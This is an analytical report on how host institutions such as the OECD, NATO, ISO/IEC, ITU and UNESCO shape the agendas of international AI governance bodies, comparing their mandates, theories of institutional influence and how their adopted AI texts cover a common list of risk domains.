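# How the host institution shapes the agenda of international AI bodies

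## The five host institutions and what it means to set an agenda

Most international work on artificial intelligence (AI) takes place in organisations that governments or national standards bodies founded for other purposes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) deals with economic policy, NATO with defence, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) with telecommunications. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards, and UNESCO covers education, science and culture. Their AI programmes differ a good deal.

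Two decisions from autumn 2022 illustrate how much a host institution can shape an agenda. Delegates to ITU's treaty conference in Bucharest adopted a resolution on AI, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022). It limits ITU's AI work to what is "within its mandate and core competencies", which in practice means networks that can support AI and AI that makes networks more efficient. It mentions "challenges" twice without naming any, and comes closest to a specific harm in a line about the digital divide. On 13 October 2022, NATO's defence ministers agreed to set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. According to NATO (2022), the board is meant to help the allies apply six principles to the AI they develop or deploy: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability,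 governability, and bias mitigation.

Much the same states produced these two very different texts. In CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, the telecoms consultant Anthony Rutkowski traces the ITU text to proposals from the United States, Canada and European administrations, and many of those governments also sit in NATO. The two organisations, one full of telecoms officials and the other of defence officials, may have shaped what the states wrote, or the states may have deliberately sent each subject to the organisation that suited it. The question is whether an organisation's mandate (the tasks and limits set by its founding treaty, charter or later decisions) and the expertise of its staff influence which AI risks receive attention, or whether member states, timing and a division of labour explain the differences.

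### The five organisations

The **OECD** collects data and drafts policy recommendations for 38 member countries, most of them rich. Every member has a seat on its Council, which decides by consensus, and committees of national officials prepare its decisions. The Digital Policy Committee handles AI, and its delegates come mainly from ministries for the economy, digital affairs and communications. Its Working Party on AI Governance, AIGO, leads the AI programme. RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, says the group mainly analyses, monitors and evaluates national AI strategies. The OECD's chronology dates the working party to March 2022, though an earlier expert group with the same acronym scoped the AI principles that the Council adopted in 2019. The permanent staff, called the secretariat, draft papers, prepare meetings and run the programme between meetings. They also maintain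 an AI Policy Observatory and several networks of outside experts. Since the OECD joined forces in 2024 with the Global Partnership on AI, a separate group of governments, 44 jurisdictions have taken part.

**NATO** is a military alliance of 32 states. Its highest body, the North Atlantic Council, acts only by consensus, and the representatives on it answer to foreign and defence ministries. Defence ministers created the AI review board, and in February 2025 the Council approved a data strategy for the alliance that NATO links to "sustainable battlespace advantage". Each member state names one person to the board. CADE's *NATO establishes review board to govern responsible use of AI* reports that these people come from various sectors, so they need not be officers or defence officials. The board's first task was a certification standard for responsible AI. The board covers only AI that the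 alliance and its member states build or use, which leaves out, for instance, a commercial chatbot that gives the public bad medical advice.

The members of **ISO and IEC** are national standards bodies rather than governments. Some are private and some state-run, and they include ANSI in the United States, DIN in Germany and SAC in China. Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) of the two organisations' joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, has handled AI since 2017. According to *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a comparison by K4DD, a British research service for diplomacy and development, 60 countries take part in SC 42, each with one vote, and it works by consensus. The national bodies nominate experts, many of them from industry, who do the drafting in working groups. Government ministries need not take part. In late 2024 the heads of the five main groups came from Canada, the United States,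 Ireland, Japan and China (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

**ITU**, founded in 1865, is the UN agency for telecommunications. It has 194 member states and more than 1,000 members from industry and academia. All the states meet every four years in a Plenipotentiary Conference, and a Council of 48 of them governs in between. The delegates come largely from communications ministries and telecoms regulators. For example, Nigeria's communications minister chaired the Council in 2026 (ITU, 2026), and the head of Qatar's regulator chaired the Plenipotentiary in Doha that November. Delegates settle texts by consensus where they can and vote on posts. *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* (Pham, 2026) reports that she won 164 of 173 votes in Doha. No one unit runs the AI work. A staff inventory in 2025 found over 100 AI activities across the general secretariat and the three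 bureaux (for radio, standards and development), with more than 40 staff active in them (ITU, *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, 2026). The best known is AI for Good, a yearly summit and year-round platform for useful applications.

**UNESCO** has 194 member states, each with one vote in a General Conference that meets every two years. An elected Executive Board supervises the programme between sessions. Delegations draw heavily on education, science and culture ministries, as well as foreign ministries. The secretariat's social and human sciences sector leads the work on AI ethics, chiefly on the Recommendation that member states adopted in 2021. RTR identifies education and culture as the areas of concentration, with an emphasis on cultural diversity. UNESCO's staff also work with governments on "readiness assessments", long questionnaires about how a country's laws, economy,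 schools and infrastructure bear on AI.

### Three relations that go by the name "host"

AIGO is fully part of the OECD. An OECD committee oversees its programme, OECD staff write its papers and OECD rules govern its meetings. In this report, "host institution" means the organisation that houses an AI initiative and supplies its secretariat, rules of procedure and legal identity.

An organisation may also provide the secretariat for a body that it does not control. ITU and UNESCO, together with a UN office for digital technology, staff the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but the General Assembly created both and set their terms. An organisation that only provides staff would probably have less influence than one that created the body, but it can still have some. ITU reports that it played an active role in selecting the panel's members, whom the General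 Assembly then appointed. In SC 42's case, ISO and IEC supply the rules and the legal identity, while ISO lists ANSI, its American member, as the secretariat. Attributing SC 42's agenda to ISO can therefore obscure the fact that an American organisation runs the subcommittee's office and that its chair is also American.

The last kind of host is a government that holds a summit. Qatar hosted ITU's 2026 conference and provided the chair, but ITU organised it, and member states submitted 287 written contributions for delegates to consider. The government in the chair has far more room to set the agenda where there is no permanent secretariat, as in the G20, a forum of large economies with a rotating presidency. In RTR's account, Brazil's presidency in 2024 stressed inequality and the effects of AI on work. South Africa's in 2025 set up a task force on AI and sustainable development and launched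 an "AI for Africa" initiative. The United States, which took over in December 2025, has treated AI mainly as a matter of innovation, growth and light regulation. The AI agenda changed with each presidency, although the membership hardly changed and no organisation's mandate did. So a shift in agenda is not by itself evidence about a host institution.

### Agendas, outputs and rival explanations

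Setting an agenda means deciding what a body will discuss or work on, whether or not anything results. It therefore helps to distinguish the agenda record from the output record. The agenda record includes documents that show what a body took up, such as work programmes, meeting agendas and lists of expert groups. One example is ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024), which covers a year of the committee's work. The output record consists of what a body published or adopted, such as principles, standards, reports and tools.

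The Doha conference shows how much the proposals states bring to a conference can differ from the priorities reported afterwards. Before it opened, states had filed six proposals to amend the 2022 resolution on AI. Rutkowski judged five of them modest. The sixth, from the United States, would have prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* noted that after the conference only authorised ITU users could open the provisional Final Acts. The priorities listed in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) include secure and interoperable AI, standards, and help for developing countries in building skills, but the list does not mention the US proposal.

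A *host effect* is a difference in a body's agenda caused by its host rather than by its members, founding date or events. If there is a host effect, the same states, working on AI at the same time in another organisation, would have set a different agenda. Nobody can test this directly, and at least two other explanations fit the same facts.

One is a *selection effect*: states choose a host because it already favours the agenda they want, so the host only appears to cause it. The Bucharest resolution partly fits this pattern. The United States Council for International Business (USCIB), a business lobby, had been wary of letting ITU expand into AI. It explained that it supported a text about making networks more efficient because this fell within ITU's mandate. Rutkowski adds that AI specialists were looking to the OECD for general guidance at the time. On this reading, the narrow mandate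 was a convenient reason for keeping AI elsewhere rather than a restraint on anyone.

The other is *specialisation*, in which each body covers the risks nearest its mandate and leaves the rest to others. The Bucharest delegates plainly had this in mind, since they noted in the resolution that UNESCO, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the ISO/IEC joint committee were already working on AI. The hosts also monitor one another's work. The OECD, ITU and UNESCO all have liaison status with SC 42, which lets them follow its drafts without a vote. Specialisation and a plain host effect can look identical from inside a single organisation. But if UNESCO dropped AI ethics, ITU's members would eventually take it up under specialisation, whereas they would continue to leave it alone if ITU's own mandate and staff were the reason they had not covered it.

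### When a tilt does harm

Even if the host effect is real, it is not obviously a problem. An organisation of telecoms regulators that concentrates on telecoms is doing its job, and its narrow focus does no harm if other bodies deal competently with the rest.

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, describe the present arrangement as a weak "regime complex", a set of institutions with no centre and only some links between them, whose work is generally siloed. They think this does little damage in some parts of AI policy. Negotiators who discuss autonomous weapons at the UN have little need to coordinate with engineers who write risk-management standards for businesses. They think the silos have done harm in the case of authoritative AI principles, because the efforts fragmented. But this fragmentation comes from several bodies doing the same thing separately, which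 is nearly the opposite of a tilted agenda.

A tilt does harm in two situations. In the first, every host leans away from the same risk and none takes it up. This can happen unintentionally, since each secretariat can reasonably assume that the matter belongs to another. In the second, a host takes up the risk but the people working on it lack the expertise. A recent ITU initiative shows how the second could arise. At its 2026 summit, AI for Good announced a group on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The group is to develop frameworks for trusted digital identity and to ensure that agents remain trustworthy throughout their lifecycle. Telecoms standards engineers know network identity well, but whether an agent will keep behaving as its makers intended is a problem from a different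 field, and the group will need people from that field. ITU can invite them, so a poor match between host and risk does not prove failure, but it is a reason to check who is taking part.

### A common list of risks

Checking this requires a list of risks that no single host drew up. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and partner institutions, provides one. It sorts 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Later sections use the seven domains to compare the hosts.

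| Domain | An example | Share of the 65 classifications that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Biased training data make a system less accurate for one group of people | 70% |
| Privacy and security | A model memorises personal data and leaks them | 68% |
| Misinformation | A model produces a false answer by accident and a user acts on it | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Criminals use AI to write cheaper, more effective malware | 71% |
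| Human-computer interaction | A person relies on a chatbot in a medical emergency | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Automation lowers the quality of jobs | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | A system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers | 75% |

As the last column shows, the average classification covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains and the widest covered 19, even though the classifications were written to list AI risks. A host that omits a domain may therefore be no more selective than a typical academic author.

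The list is a limited measure. It leaves out benefits, and much of ITU's work under AI for Good concerns useful applications, so an organisation can do a great deal of work on AI and barely appear in it. The domains are also broad. Severe risks from advanced AI, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable systems through misuse or loss of human control, fall partly under malicious use and partly under system safety, which also covers ordinary unreliability. SC 42's standards on the robustness of neural networks and a study of AI systems that escape human control would both count as system safety, so a host's presence in that domain tells us little unless we know which of the two problems it is working on.

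## Why a host might shape the agenda, and what each theory predicts

A list of risks can show that the OECD and UNESCO cover different ones, but not why. For example, the OECD publishes heavily on AI and productivity, which looks like a host effect because the OECD is an economic organisation. But at least five explanations fit this pattern, most of them older than any AI programme. The cause could be the organisation's mandate, its staff, its most powerful members, the governments and firms that choose where to take an issue, or other organisations working in related areas.

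### Mandate

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) presume that states design international institutions to further their own goals, so differences in membership, scope or voting rules reflect the problems that states were trying to solve. If a new issue arose, such as trade in cloned organs (their example), governments would first ask whether they needed an international arrangement at all, then whether they could extend an existing one to cover it. They would consider creating a new one only if no existing one was suitable.

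The article explains why institutions are designed as they are, so applying it to their agendas is an inference. States set an organisation's scope to suit one problem, and the design is then slow to change. Koremenos and colleagues note that Japan and Germany still played modest roles in the UN in 2001, because they had been unable to reverse the decision of 1944–45 to leave them off the Security Council. Delegates and officials therefore have to present a new subject as a case of the original problem. At the OECD, they present AI as a possible source of growth, which leads to papers on productivity.

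Institutions can interpret their mandates broadly. The core task of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is macroeconomic stability, but an Australian Treasury paper quoted in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu, 2026) states that "virtually every aspect of an economy can be said to be macro-economically relevant". A former senior IMF official told Liu that the mandate had stayed the same while the definition of what was "macro-critical" kept changing. The IMF now has a trust that supports financing for climate and health. If a mandate for economic stability reaches that far, the OECD's could surely cover a loss of human control over AI, which would harm economies. So the mandate alone does not explain why the papers were about productivity.

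A defender can answer that a mandate shapes how an organisation takes up a subject, even when it does not keep the subject out. The World Health Organization, for instance, took up climate change as a threat to health. Stretching a mandate can also draw objections. In 2023 a senior US Treasury official said that the IMF "should not be experts on climate issues", at a time when the US government favoured international cooperation on climate. This reply works, but it narrows the claim, because a mandate would then predict an organisation's angle on AI better than it predicts which risks the organisation covers. And in the IMF's case, the Fund's most powerful member tried to enforce the limit.

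### Staff culture and expertise

*The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (Barnett and Finnemore, 1999) draws on the sociologist Max Weber to argue that officials in a secretariat have authority of their own, partly because people defer to impersonal rules and partly because the officials have expertise that others lack. Officials use that authority when they sort the world into categories. The UN refugee agency's definition of "refugee", for example, strongly influences who counts as one. Many of these categories come from professional training, which teaches doctors to value life above all else and economists to value efficiency.

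Their strongest example comes from James Ferguson, who compared a World Bank report on Lesotho with the country itself. The report described a country that historians and geographers would hardly have recognized, but its problems were exactly those the Bank knew how to solve. On this account, an OECD economist writing about AI will look for its effect on output without being told to, because output is what economists know how to measure.

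Sceptics reply that the categories staff use mostly suit strong states, so what looks like staff influence is really government influence. Barnett and Finnemore accept that this may be so but want it tested, which they say never happens in theories that rule out staff autonomy from the start. They point to studies of human rights, weapons taboos and environmental practices in which organisations successfully promoted policies that strong states did not at first support. How far their argument applies to AI depends on the host. Their main cases, the World Bank and the UN refugee agency, have large staffs that run their own operations. In SC 42, outside experts do the drafting, so a secretariat's culture has little to influence. Staff culture is more likely to matter at the OECD, where staff write the papers.

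### Control by powerful states

*Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) treats an international organisation as an agent and its member states as principals. Delegation is a "conditional grant of authority" that the principal can revoke. States control the agent by screening, monitoring and, if necessary, sanctioning it. The agent's autonomy is the room for independent action that remains, and slack is independent action that the states do not want. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, for instance, had wide discretion over which sites to visit but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for specific results. On this theory, the OECD would write about productivity because its member governments approve its programme and care about growth.

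Under this framework, the strongest state does not necessarily get its way. At the OECD the principal is a Council that decides by consensus, so the lead state has to exert any extra influence through money, appointments or the staff's guesses about what it would welcome. Liu tests the last of these routes on job adverts from 234 organisations and argues that officials act on their own initiative but follow the leading member's priorities, because their budgets and careers depend on its support. This would help explain why the Asian Development Bank has rebranded itself as Asia's climate bank while the Islamic Development Bank, which has a similar core mandate, gives climate less attention.

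Barnett and Finnemore object that a principal-agent analysis has to specify in advance what the agents want, which is difficult when the principals created the agent and wrote its mission. Otherwise the analyst can explain any agenda, as control if staff do what governments like and as slack if they do not. Hawkins and colleagues reply that the framework deliberately leaves preferences for more specific theories to supply. That is reasonable for a framework, but anyone who uses it to explain an AI agenda has to supply them first, by recording what the lead state wanted, from its own strategies and speeches, before looking at what the host did.

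### Selection

Governments and firms also choose where to raise an issue. *Forum shopping in global governance* (Murphy-Gregory and Kellow, 2013) describes forum shopping as pursuing a policy aim in whichever arena has rules and characteristics that suit it. Trade disputes are the clearest examples. *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (Busch, 2007) explains that a country in a regional trade agreement can file a complaint there, file it at the World Trade Organization (WTO), or not file one, and that it chooses strategically. *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy* (Davis, 2009) argues that the WTO's rules filter the most difficult issues into its own negotiations and disputes, while governments settle easier ones elsewhere. If so, comparing the two sets of cases could lead someone to conclude wrongly that WTO procedures make disputes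 difficult.

In negotiations over patents, both sides have chosen venues that suited them. According to Koremenos and colleagues, the countries that generate most patents moved the subject from the World Intellectual Property Organization, the obvious venue, to the WTO, which offered better enforcement. Helfer (2004) describes in *Regime Shifting* how developing countries and their allies have shifted negotiations the other way, into bodies dealing with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, because those bodies' mandates were closer to their interests. The texts on patents differ from one venue to another, but much of the difference comes from the aims of those who chose the venue. Likewise, a finance ministry that wants figures on AI and growth will probably ask the OECD, and a government worried about cultural diversity will go to UNESCO.

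The selection explanation seems to undermine itself, however, because governments would have no reason to shop around if every venue gave the same result. One answer is that they may be choosing between membership or enforcement rules, as with patents, rather than between hosts' staff and subject matter. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review discussed below, observes that clubs such as the OECD and the G20 can often move faster than larger forums because their members already agree to some extent. Selection and a real host effect can also coexist. In that case, a plain comparison of two hosts' documents exaggerates the host effect, because it counts what governments brought with them as something the host did.

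### Division of labour

A host may also avoid work that others already do. In *Organizational Ecology and Organizational Diversity in Global Governance*, an early version of *Organizational Ecology and Institutional Change in Global Governance* (2016), Abbott, Green and Keohane borrow from a branch of sociology that studies organisations roughly as biologists study species. A niche is the set of conditions and resources that a type of organisation needs, including authority, legitimacy, money and members. As a niche fills up, these become harder to obtain. An organisation can then compete, cooperate, or adapt by moving to where it has fewer rivals. Three bodies compete to regulate carbon emissions from aviation, for example. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, instead started in sustainable forestry, which had no binding international rules.

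On this theory, the OECD would work on economics because UNESCO already covers ethics and ITU covers networks. Nobody has to plan this, unlike the division of labour that the Bucharest delegates had in mind. Abbott and colleagues doubt that intergovernmental organisations can move so freely between subjects. Charters confine them to certain subjects and stop them from dropping any of them, which partly explains why private regulators have multiplied faster. The theory therefore applies only loosely to the five hosts here.

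The theory also has to explain considerable overlap. The OECD, UNESCO and NATO have each adopted general principles for AI, which we would hardly expect if organisations were avoiding one another. One reason for the mismatch, according to *How Did Environmental Governance Become Complex?*, is that work on organisational ecology in international relations has concentrated on competition and neglected mutualism, in which organisations help one another to thrive. UNESCO's work on ethics might, for instance, make it easier for OECD officials to justify their own. Abbott and colleagues have a partial answer. In their model, growing numbers at first make a new type of organisation more widely accepted, and competition dominates only later. If AI programmes behave the same way, we should expect early overlap followed by specialisation. But the theory then fits both overlap and specialisation, unless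 someone says beforehand when the crowding should begin.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

All five explanations predict that an economic organisation will publish papers on productivity, because the causes they describe share an origin. Governments that found an economic organisation give it an economic mandate. Its managers hire economists, and members send delegates from economy ministries, who bring economic questions. Other organisations then have less reason to work on economics. More papers on productivity would therefore not help distinguish the explanations, but a case in which one cause changes while the others stay much the same would.

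The table sets out what to expect in five such cases if each explanation were the only one at work.

| What happens | Mandate | Staff culture | Control by lead state | Selection | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same members move the work to a new host | Agenda moves towards the new host's field | Agenda moves once the new host's staff do the drafting | Little change if the lead state is the same | Agenda was already shifting before the move | Agenda moves towards gaps near the new host |
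| The lead state changes its priorities, or another state becomes the lead, under the same host | Little change | Little change at first | Agenda follows the lead state | New priorities go to another venue | Little change |
| The same expert works under two hosts | Different topics, each within the host's remit | Same framing if training matters most, different if house culture does | Work differs where the lead states differ | Work differs from the first commission onwards | Expert leaves out what the other host covers |
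| A host hires from a new profession, with its mandate unchanged | Same field, little change | New problems and terms appear | Change only where the lead state wants it | Little change unless governments bring new requests | Little change unless the hires fill a gap |
| Another organisation drops a subject | No change | No change | No change unless the lead state asks | Governments look for another venue that suits them | A nearby host takes it up |

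A move to a new host is an obvious test of the host's influence, but the results are easy to misread because governments decide on the move. The governments that brought the Global Partnership on AI into the OECD in 2024 presumably had some idea of how the move would affect its work. A change in the agenda after a move is evidence of the host's influence only if the agenda was steady beforehand.

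An election in the lead state provides a cleaner test, since few voters have the OECD in mind. But something else may change in the same months, such as the release of a striking new AI model, so a fair test also needs a comparison with a host that has a different lead state over the same period. Comparing one expert's work under two hosts takes much less work, since it requires only two papers on similar questions. However, experts tend to accept invitations that suit them, and one person's habits are weak evidence about an institution.

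These influences are also likely to combine. If Liu is right that officials anticipate what the lead state wants, new hiring and then new topics should follow a change in that state's priorities, with no formal instruction on record. Someone who looked only at the hiring would attribute the new topics to the staff rather than to the lead state.

### Would a new host avoid the problem?

If existing hosts tilt the agenda, one remedy is to build an organisation for AI alone. *International AI Institutions* (2023), a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, distinguishes several options. Governments can rely on national laws that have effects abroad, apply existing international rules to AI, adapt existing organisations, copy the model of an older organisation, or invent a new kind. The review focuses on new institutions, for which it collects 49 proposals, because they may respond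 better to the novelty, stakes and technical features of advanced AI. It also warns that governments have come to prefer extending existing norms and institutions. Some of the proposals for adapting existing institutions would change the mandate or composition of a body such as the IEC or UNESCO's AI research centre. Those proposals rest on the assumption that mandate and composition matter.

One reason for the preference is the work involved in creating and belonging to a new intergovernmental organisation. Abbott and colleagues point out that states must negotiate its mandate, voting, oversight and funding, and that every such organisation draws its members from the same 193 states, whose governments grow tired of the burden.

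Existing organisations would also influence a new one. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) finds that officials of existing bodies regularly help states to design new ones. Sometimes they have broad discretion, even when they openly oppose what the states want. A new body can also inherit the habits of older ones through its staff, and the UN's new scientific panel on AI already relies on staff from ITU and UNESCO.

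A body set up for the most advanced AI would also have difficulty deciding whom to employ. The review describes a proposed intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, which would establish a scientific position on the risks of such systems. It reports that the commission's proposers worry that risks still "on the horizon" are difficult to study. The World Bank could recruit from an established profession of economists, but this commission would have to decide which kinds of expert it needed. If Barnett and Finnemore are right, that decision would settle much of its agenda.

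The new body's mandate would also be written in a particular year, and the review leaves open what rules should govern updating it as AI develops. Koremenos and colleagues describe a device that could help. Commodity agreements typically run for five to seven years and then expire unless members renegotiate them. A similar clause would oblige an AI body's members to reconsider its mandate at fixed intervals, even if its staff saw no need to change it.

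## What founding mandates and adopted texts say about risk

The charters that created the five host institutions have no expiry date, so their members don't have to reconsider them. The texts on AI that members adopt under those charters change faster. OECD members adopted a Recommendation on AI in May 2019, rewrote its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised its principles in May 2024. NATO allies agreed an AI strategy in 2021 and a revised one in July 2024. Comparing these texts shows what governments could agree to put in writing at each institution, but it is weaker evidence of why the texts differ, because they rarely record who asked for a line or who had one removed.

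### The clauses behind the texts

The OECD Council adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) under Article 5(b) of the organisation's 1960 Convention, which only allows it to make recommendations. The first aim listed in Article 1 of the Convention is "the highest sustainable economic growth and employment and a rising standard of living". The Recommendation's preamble stays close to that aim. In it, governments describe trust as a key factor in the spread of AI, want policies that preserve "economic incentives to innovate", and hope to make trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

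In Article 3 of NATO's founding treaty, the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, the allies promise to "maintain and develop their individual and collective capacity to resist armed attack". NATO's 2021 strategy ties AI to the alliance's three core tasks of collective defence, crisis management and cooperative security. In the preamble to UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), member states recall that their organisation exists to "contribute to peace and security by promoting collaboration among nations through education" and its other fields. ISO's Statutes task it with promoting standards with a view to "facilitating international exchange of goods and services". The first purpose listed in ITU's Constitution is cooperation for the "improvement and rational use of telecommunications of all kinds".

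The clearest evidence of how tightly such clauses bind comes from texts in which members refer to them. In the scope clause of the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, as reproduced by AI4Europe, UNESCO's members said they would address ethical issues only "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate". They then wrote eleven chapters of policy advice, including one on the economy and labour and one on health, subjects for which the UN has other agencies. ITU's delegates set themselves almost the same limit in Resolution 214, adopted in Bucharest in 2022, and kept to it. They also listed which UN body has a role in which use of digital technology, with the World Health Organization for health, the Food and Agriculture Organization for farming and the UN Conference on Trade and Development for business.

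UNESCO and ITU have nearly the same members and adopted nearly the same limiting phrase, but UNESCO's text is very broad and ITU's is very narrow. UNESCO's wider founding clause must be part of the reason, since almost any social question touches education, science or culture. But the United States, which had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, was absent when UNESCO's members adopted their text in 2021, whereas it helped to write the first draft of ITU's. The adopted ITU resolution has the title that Canada and the United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022) proposed three weeks before the Bucharest conference, with the abbreviation spelled out. That draft may explain the narrowness of ITU's text as much as ITU's constitution, which is about telecommunications, does.

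### Who suffers the harm and who has to act

The OECD text is addressed to governments and to "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in an AI system's life, from designers to the organisations that run it. AI actors should manage risks at every stage. The revised text lists these risks as harmful bias, threats to human rights (including safety, security and privacy), and threats to labour and intellectual property rights. Governments should invest in research, support an "AI-enabling ecosystem", adapt their rules to encourage innovation and competition, prepare workers for changes in the labour market, and cooperate internationally. The people harmed are mostly workers and individuals affected by a decision. The text is not legally binding, though the OECD expects governments that adhere to a recommendation to do their best to carry it out.

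The text adopted by UNESCO's members covers a wider range of harms, including those to people, societies, the environment and ecosystems. It also mentions the human mind, in part because AI affects how people think and decide. Every actor in an AI system's life cycle has duties, which the American Society of International Law (ASIL) summarises as respecting human rights, helping ecosystems to flourish, ensuring diversity and safety, protecting data and being more transparent. States, however, are responsible for most of the detailed work. The text also sets a few flat rules of a kind that the OECD's does not. Nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and no state should grant an AI system legal personality.

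The NATO strategies describe two sources of harm. The allies' own AI systems may behave in unintended ways, which the six principles address, and enemies may tamper with those systems or use AI of their own. The 2021 text has a separate section on "interference, manipulation, or sabotage", for which NATO plans security certification and audits that stress-test the systems. The strategies require action only from NATO and its members.

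ISO and IEC published the two relevant standards in 2023, and both are written for a single organisation, such as a company. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system. Top management adopts an AI policy, staff assess the risks and choose how to treat them, and the organisation compares its safeguards with an annex of 38 controls. It then audits itself and makes improvements, and an outside auditor can certify the system. ISO/IEC 23894 provides guidance on risk, without certification. It builds on ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, so a chatbot that misleads customers counts as a risk insofar as the company aims not to mislead them or could suffer for it. ISO/IEC 42001 partly compensates for this focus on the organisation's objectives by requiring a separate assessment of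 what a system could do to individuals, groups and societies.

ITU's Resolution 214 places duties almost entirely on ITU's own officials, who must coordinate, share information and report every year to the Council. The one specific harm in the text is the digital divide, which harms people by leaving them with too little AI, or too little of the network it needs. The divide is also a concern throughout ITU's development work. ITU's *WTDC-25 Provisional Final Report* (2025), on a conference in Baku, describes an action plan that gives particular attention to the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states.

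### One problem in five versions

Bias illustrates these differences well because four of the five organisations deal with it directly.

OECD governments put "harmful bias" first in their list of risks and include fairness and non-discrimination among the values that AI actors should respect. As one remedy, they propose that governments consider funding open datasets and encourage private investment in them, so that researchers have representative data that also respects privacy. The underlying argument is that people will not adopt technology they distrust, and a biased system gives them reason to distrust it.

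UNESCO's members start from dignity, meaning the equal worth of every human being. On this view, a biased decision wrongs a person even if nobody loses money or customers. Developers and users of AI should therefore make all reasonable efforts to avoid such decisions, and people should have an effective remedy against "discrimination and biased algorithmic determination". A chapter on gender adds that governments should keep stereotypes out of AI systems and set aside public money to do so.

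NATO's allies promise to minimise "unintended bias" in applications and data, and single out bias based on traits such as gender and ethnicity. The word "unintended" leaves room for distinctions the military must make. A system that helps to choose targets has to treat soldiers and civilians differently, as required by international humanitarian law, which the allies cite under their principle of lawfulness. The revised strategy again mentions bias, this time as a defect in data, since systems need "trusted, quality data" to work. The summaries contain no remedy for people wronged by a biased system.

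ISO and IEC treat bias mainly as something to measure. Their vocabulary standard for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, defines it as a "systematic difference in treatment", which may or may not be unfair. ISO/IEC 42001 lists fairness as one of eleven objectives that an organisation might adopt. The organisation decides what fair treatment requires, records the decision, and checks whether it has kept to it. An auditor who finds this process in order can certify a company even if OECD or UNESCO delegates might consider its standard of fairness low. ITU's resolution does not address bias.

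The texts differ on transparency in much the same way. OECD governments want people harmed by a system, such as someone refused a loan, to get enough information to challenge its output. NATO's principle requires systems to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and its examples are review methods and checks by NATO or national authorities, so the information is meant for inspectors with security clearance. Both organisations list "explainability" among their principles, so comparing only the lists would not reveal this difference.

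### The texts on the common list

The table classifies the texts using the seven domains of MIT's risk list. None of the organisations sorts risks this way, so the placements are this report's interpretation, and another reader might move a few of them.

| Domain | OECD Recommendation (2019, revised 2024) | UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | NATO strategies (2021 and 2024) | ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 (2023) | ITU Resolution 214 (2022) |
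|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Harmful bias, discrimination | Discrimination, gender stereotypes | Unintended bias, gender-based violence | Unfair treatment | None |
| Privacy and security | Privacy, data protection, digital security | Privacy, data protection | Interference with allied systems; nothing on privacy | Privacy, security | None |
| Misinformation | False information that AI amplifies | False information, weak media literacy | None | None | None |
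| Malicious actors and misuse | Intentional misuse | Mass surveillance, social scoring | Hostile use of AI, disinformation | Foreseeable misuse | None |
| Human-computer interaction | Loss of autonomy, not knowing that one is dealing with AI | Manipulation, mistaking machines for people | Accountability in teams of humans and machines | Level of automation | None |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Job losses, inequality, weak competition, environment | Jobs, cultural diversity, gaps between countries, ecosystems | Changes in the workforce, energy use | Environmental impact, effects on societies | Digital divides |
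| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Malfunction, undesired behaviour | Safety risks, loss of human oversight | Unreliable systems, unintended behaviour | Lack of robustness, faults in hardware and learning | None |

The OECD and UNESCO texts touch on all seven domains, the NATO strategies and the ISO/IEC standards each touch on six, and ITU's resolution touches on one. The NATO strategies miss the misinformation domain only because deliberate disinformation falls under misuse in the MIT list. The four sets of texts other than ITU's all contain some version of fairness, transparency, robustness, security, accountability and human oversight.

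A military alliance has written about gender bias and an economic organisation about disinformation, which counts against a strong host effect. If an organisation's purpose decided which risks its members could see, neither would have had much reason to cover these subjects.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the texts are not independent. The OECD's came first. An informal group of more than 50 experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the result in May 2019. A month later the leaders of the G20, including those of China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from it. UNESCO's General Conference decided in November 2019 that its own instrument was "timely and relevant", according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). NATO acknowledges that its principles draw on "relevant work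 in applicable international fora" as well as on the allies' own approaches. Membership also overlaps, since 26 of NATO's 32 members belong to the OECD. One group of officials and experts may have spread the same view among all four bodies. Even so, a host with strong influence over content would have removed the items that did not suit it, and these hosts mostly did not.

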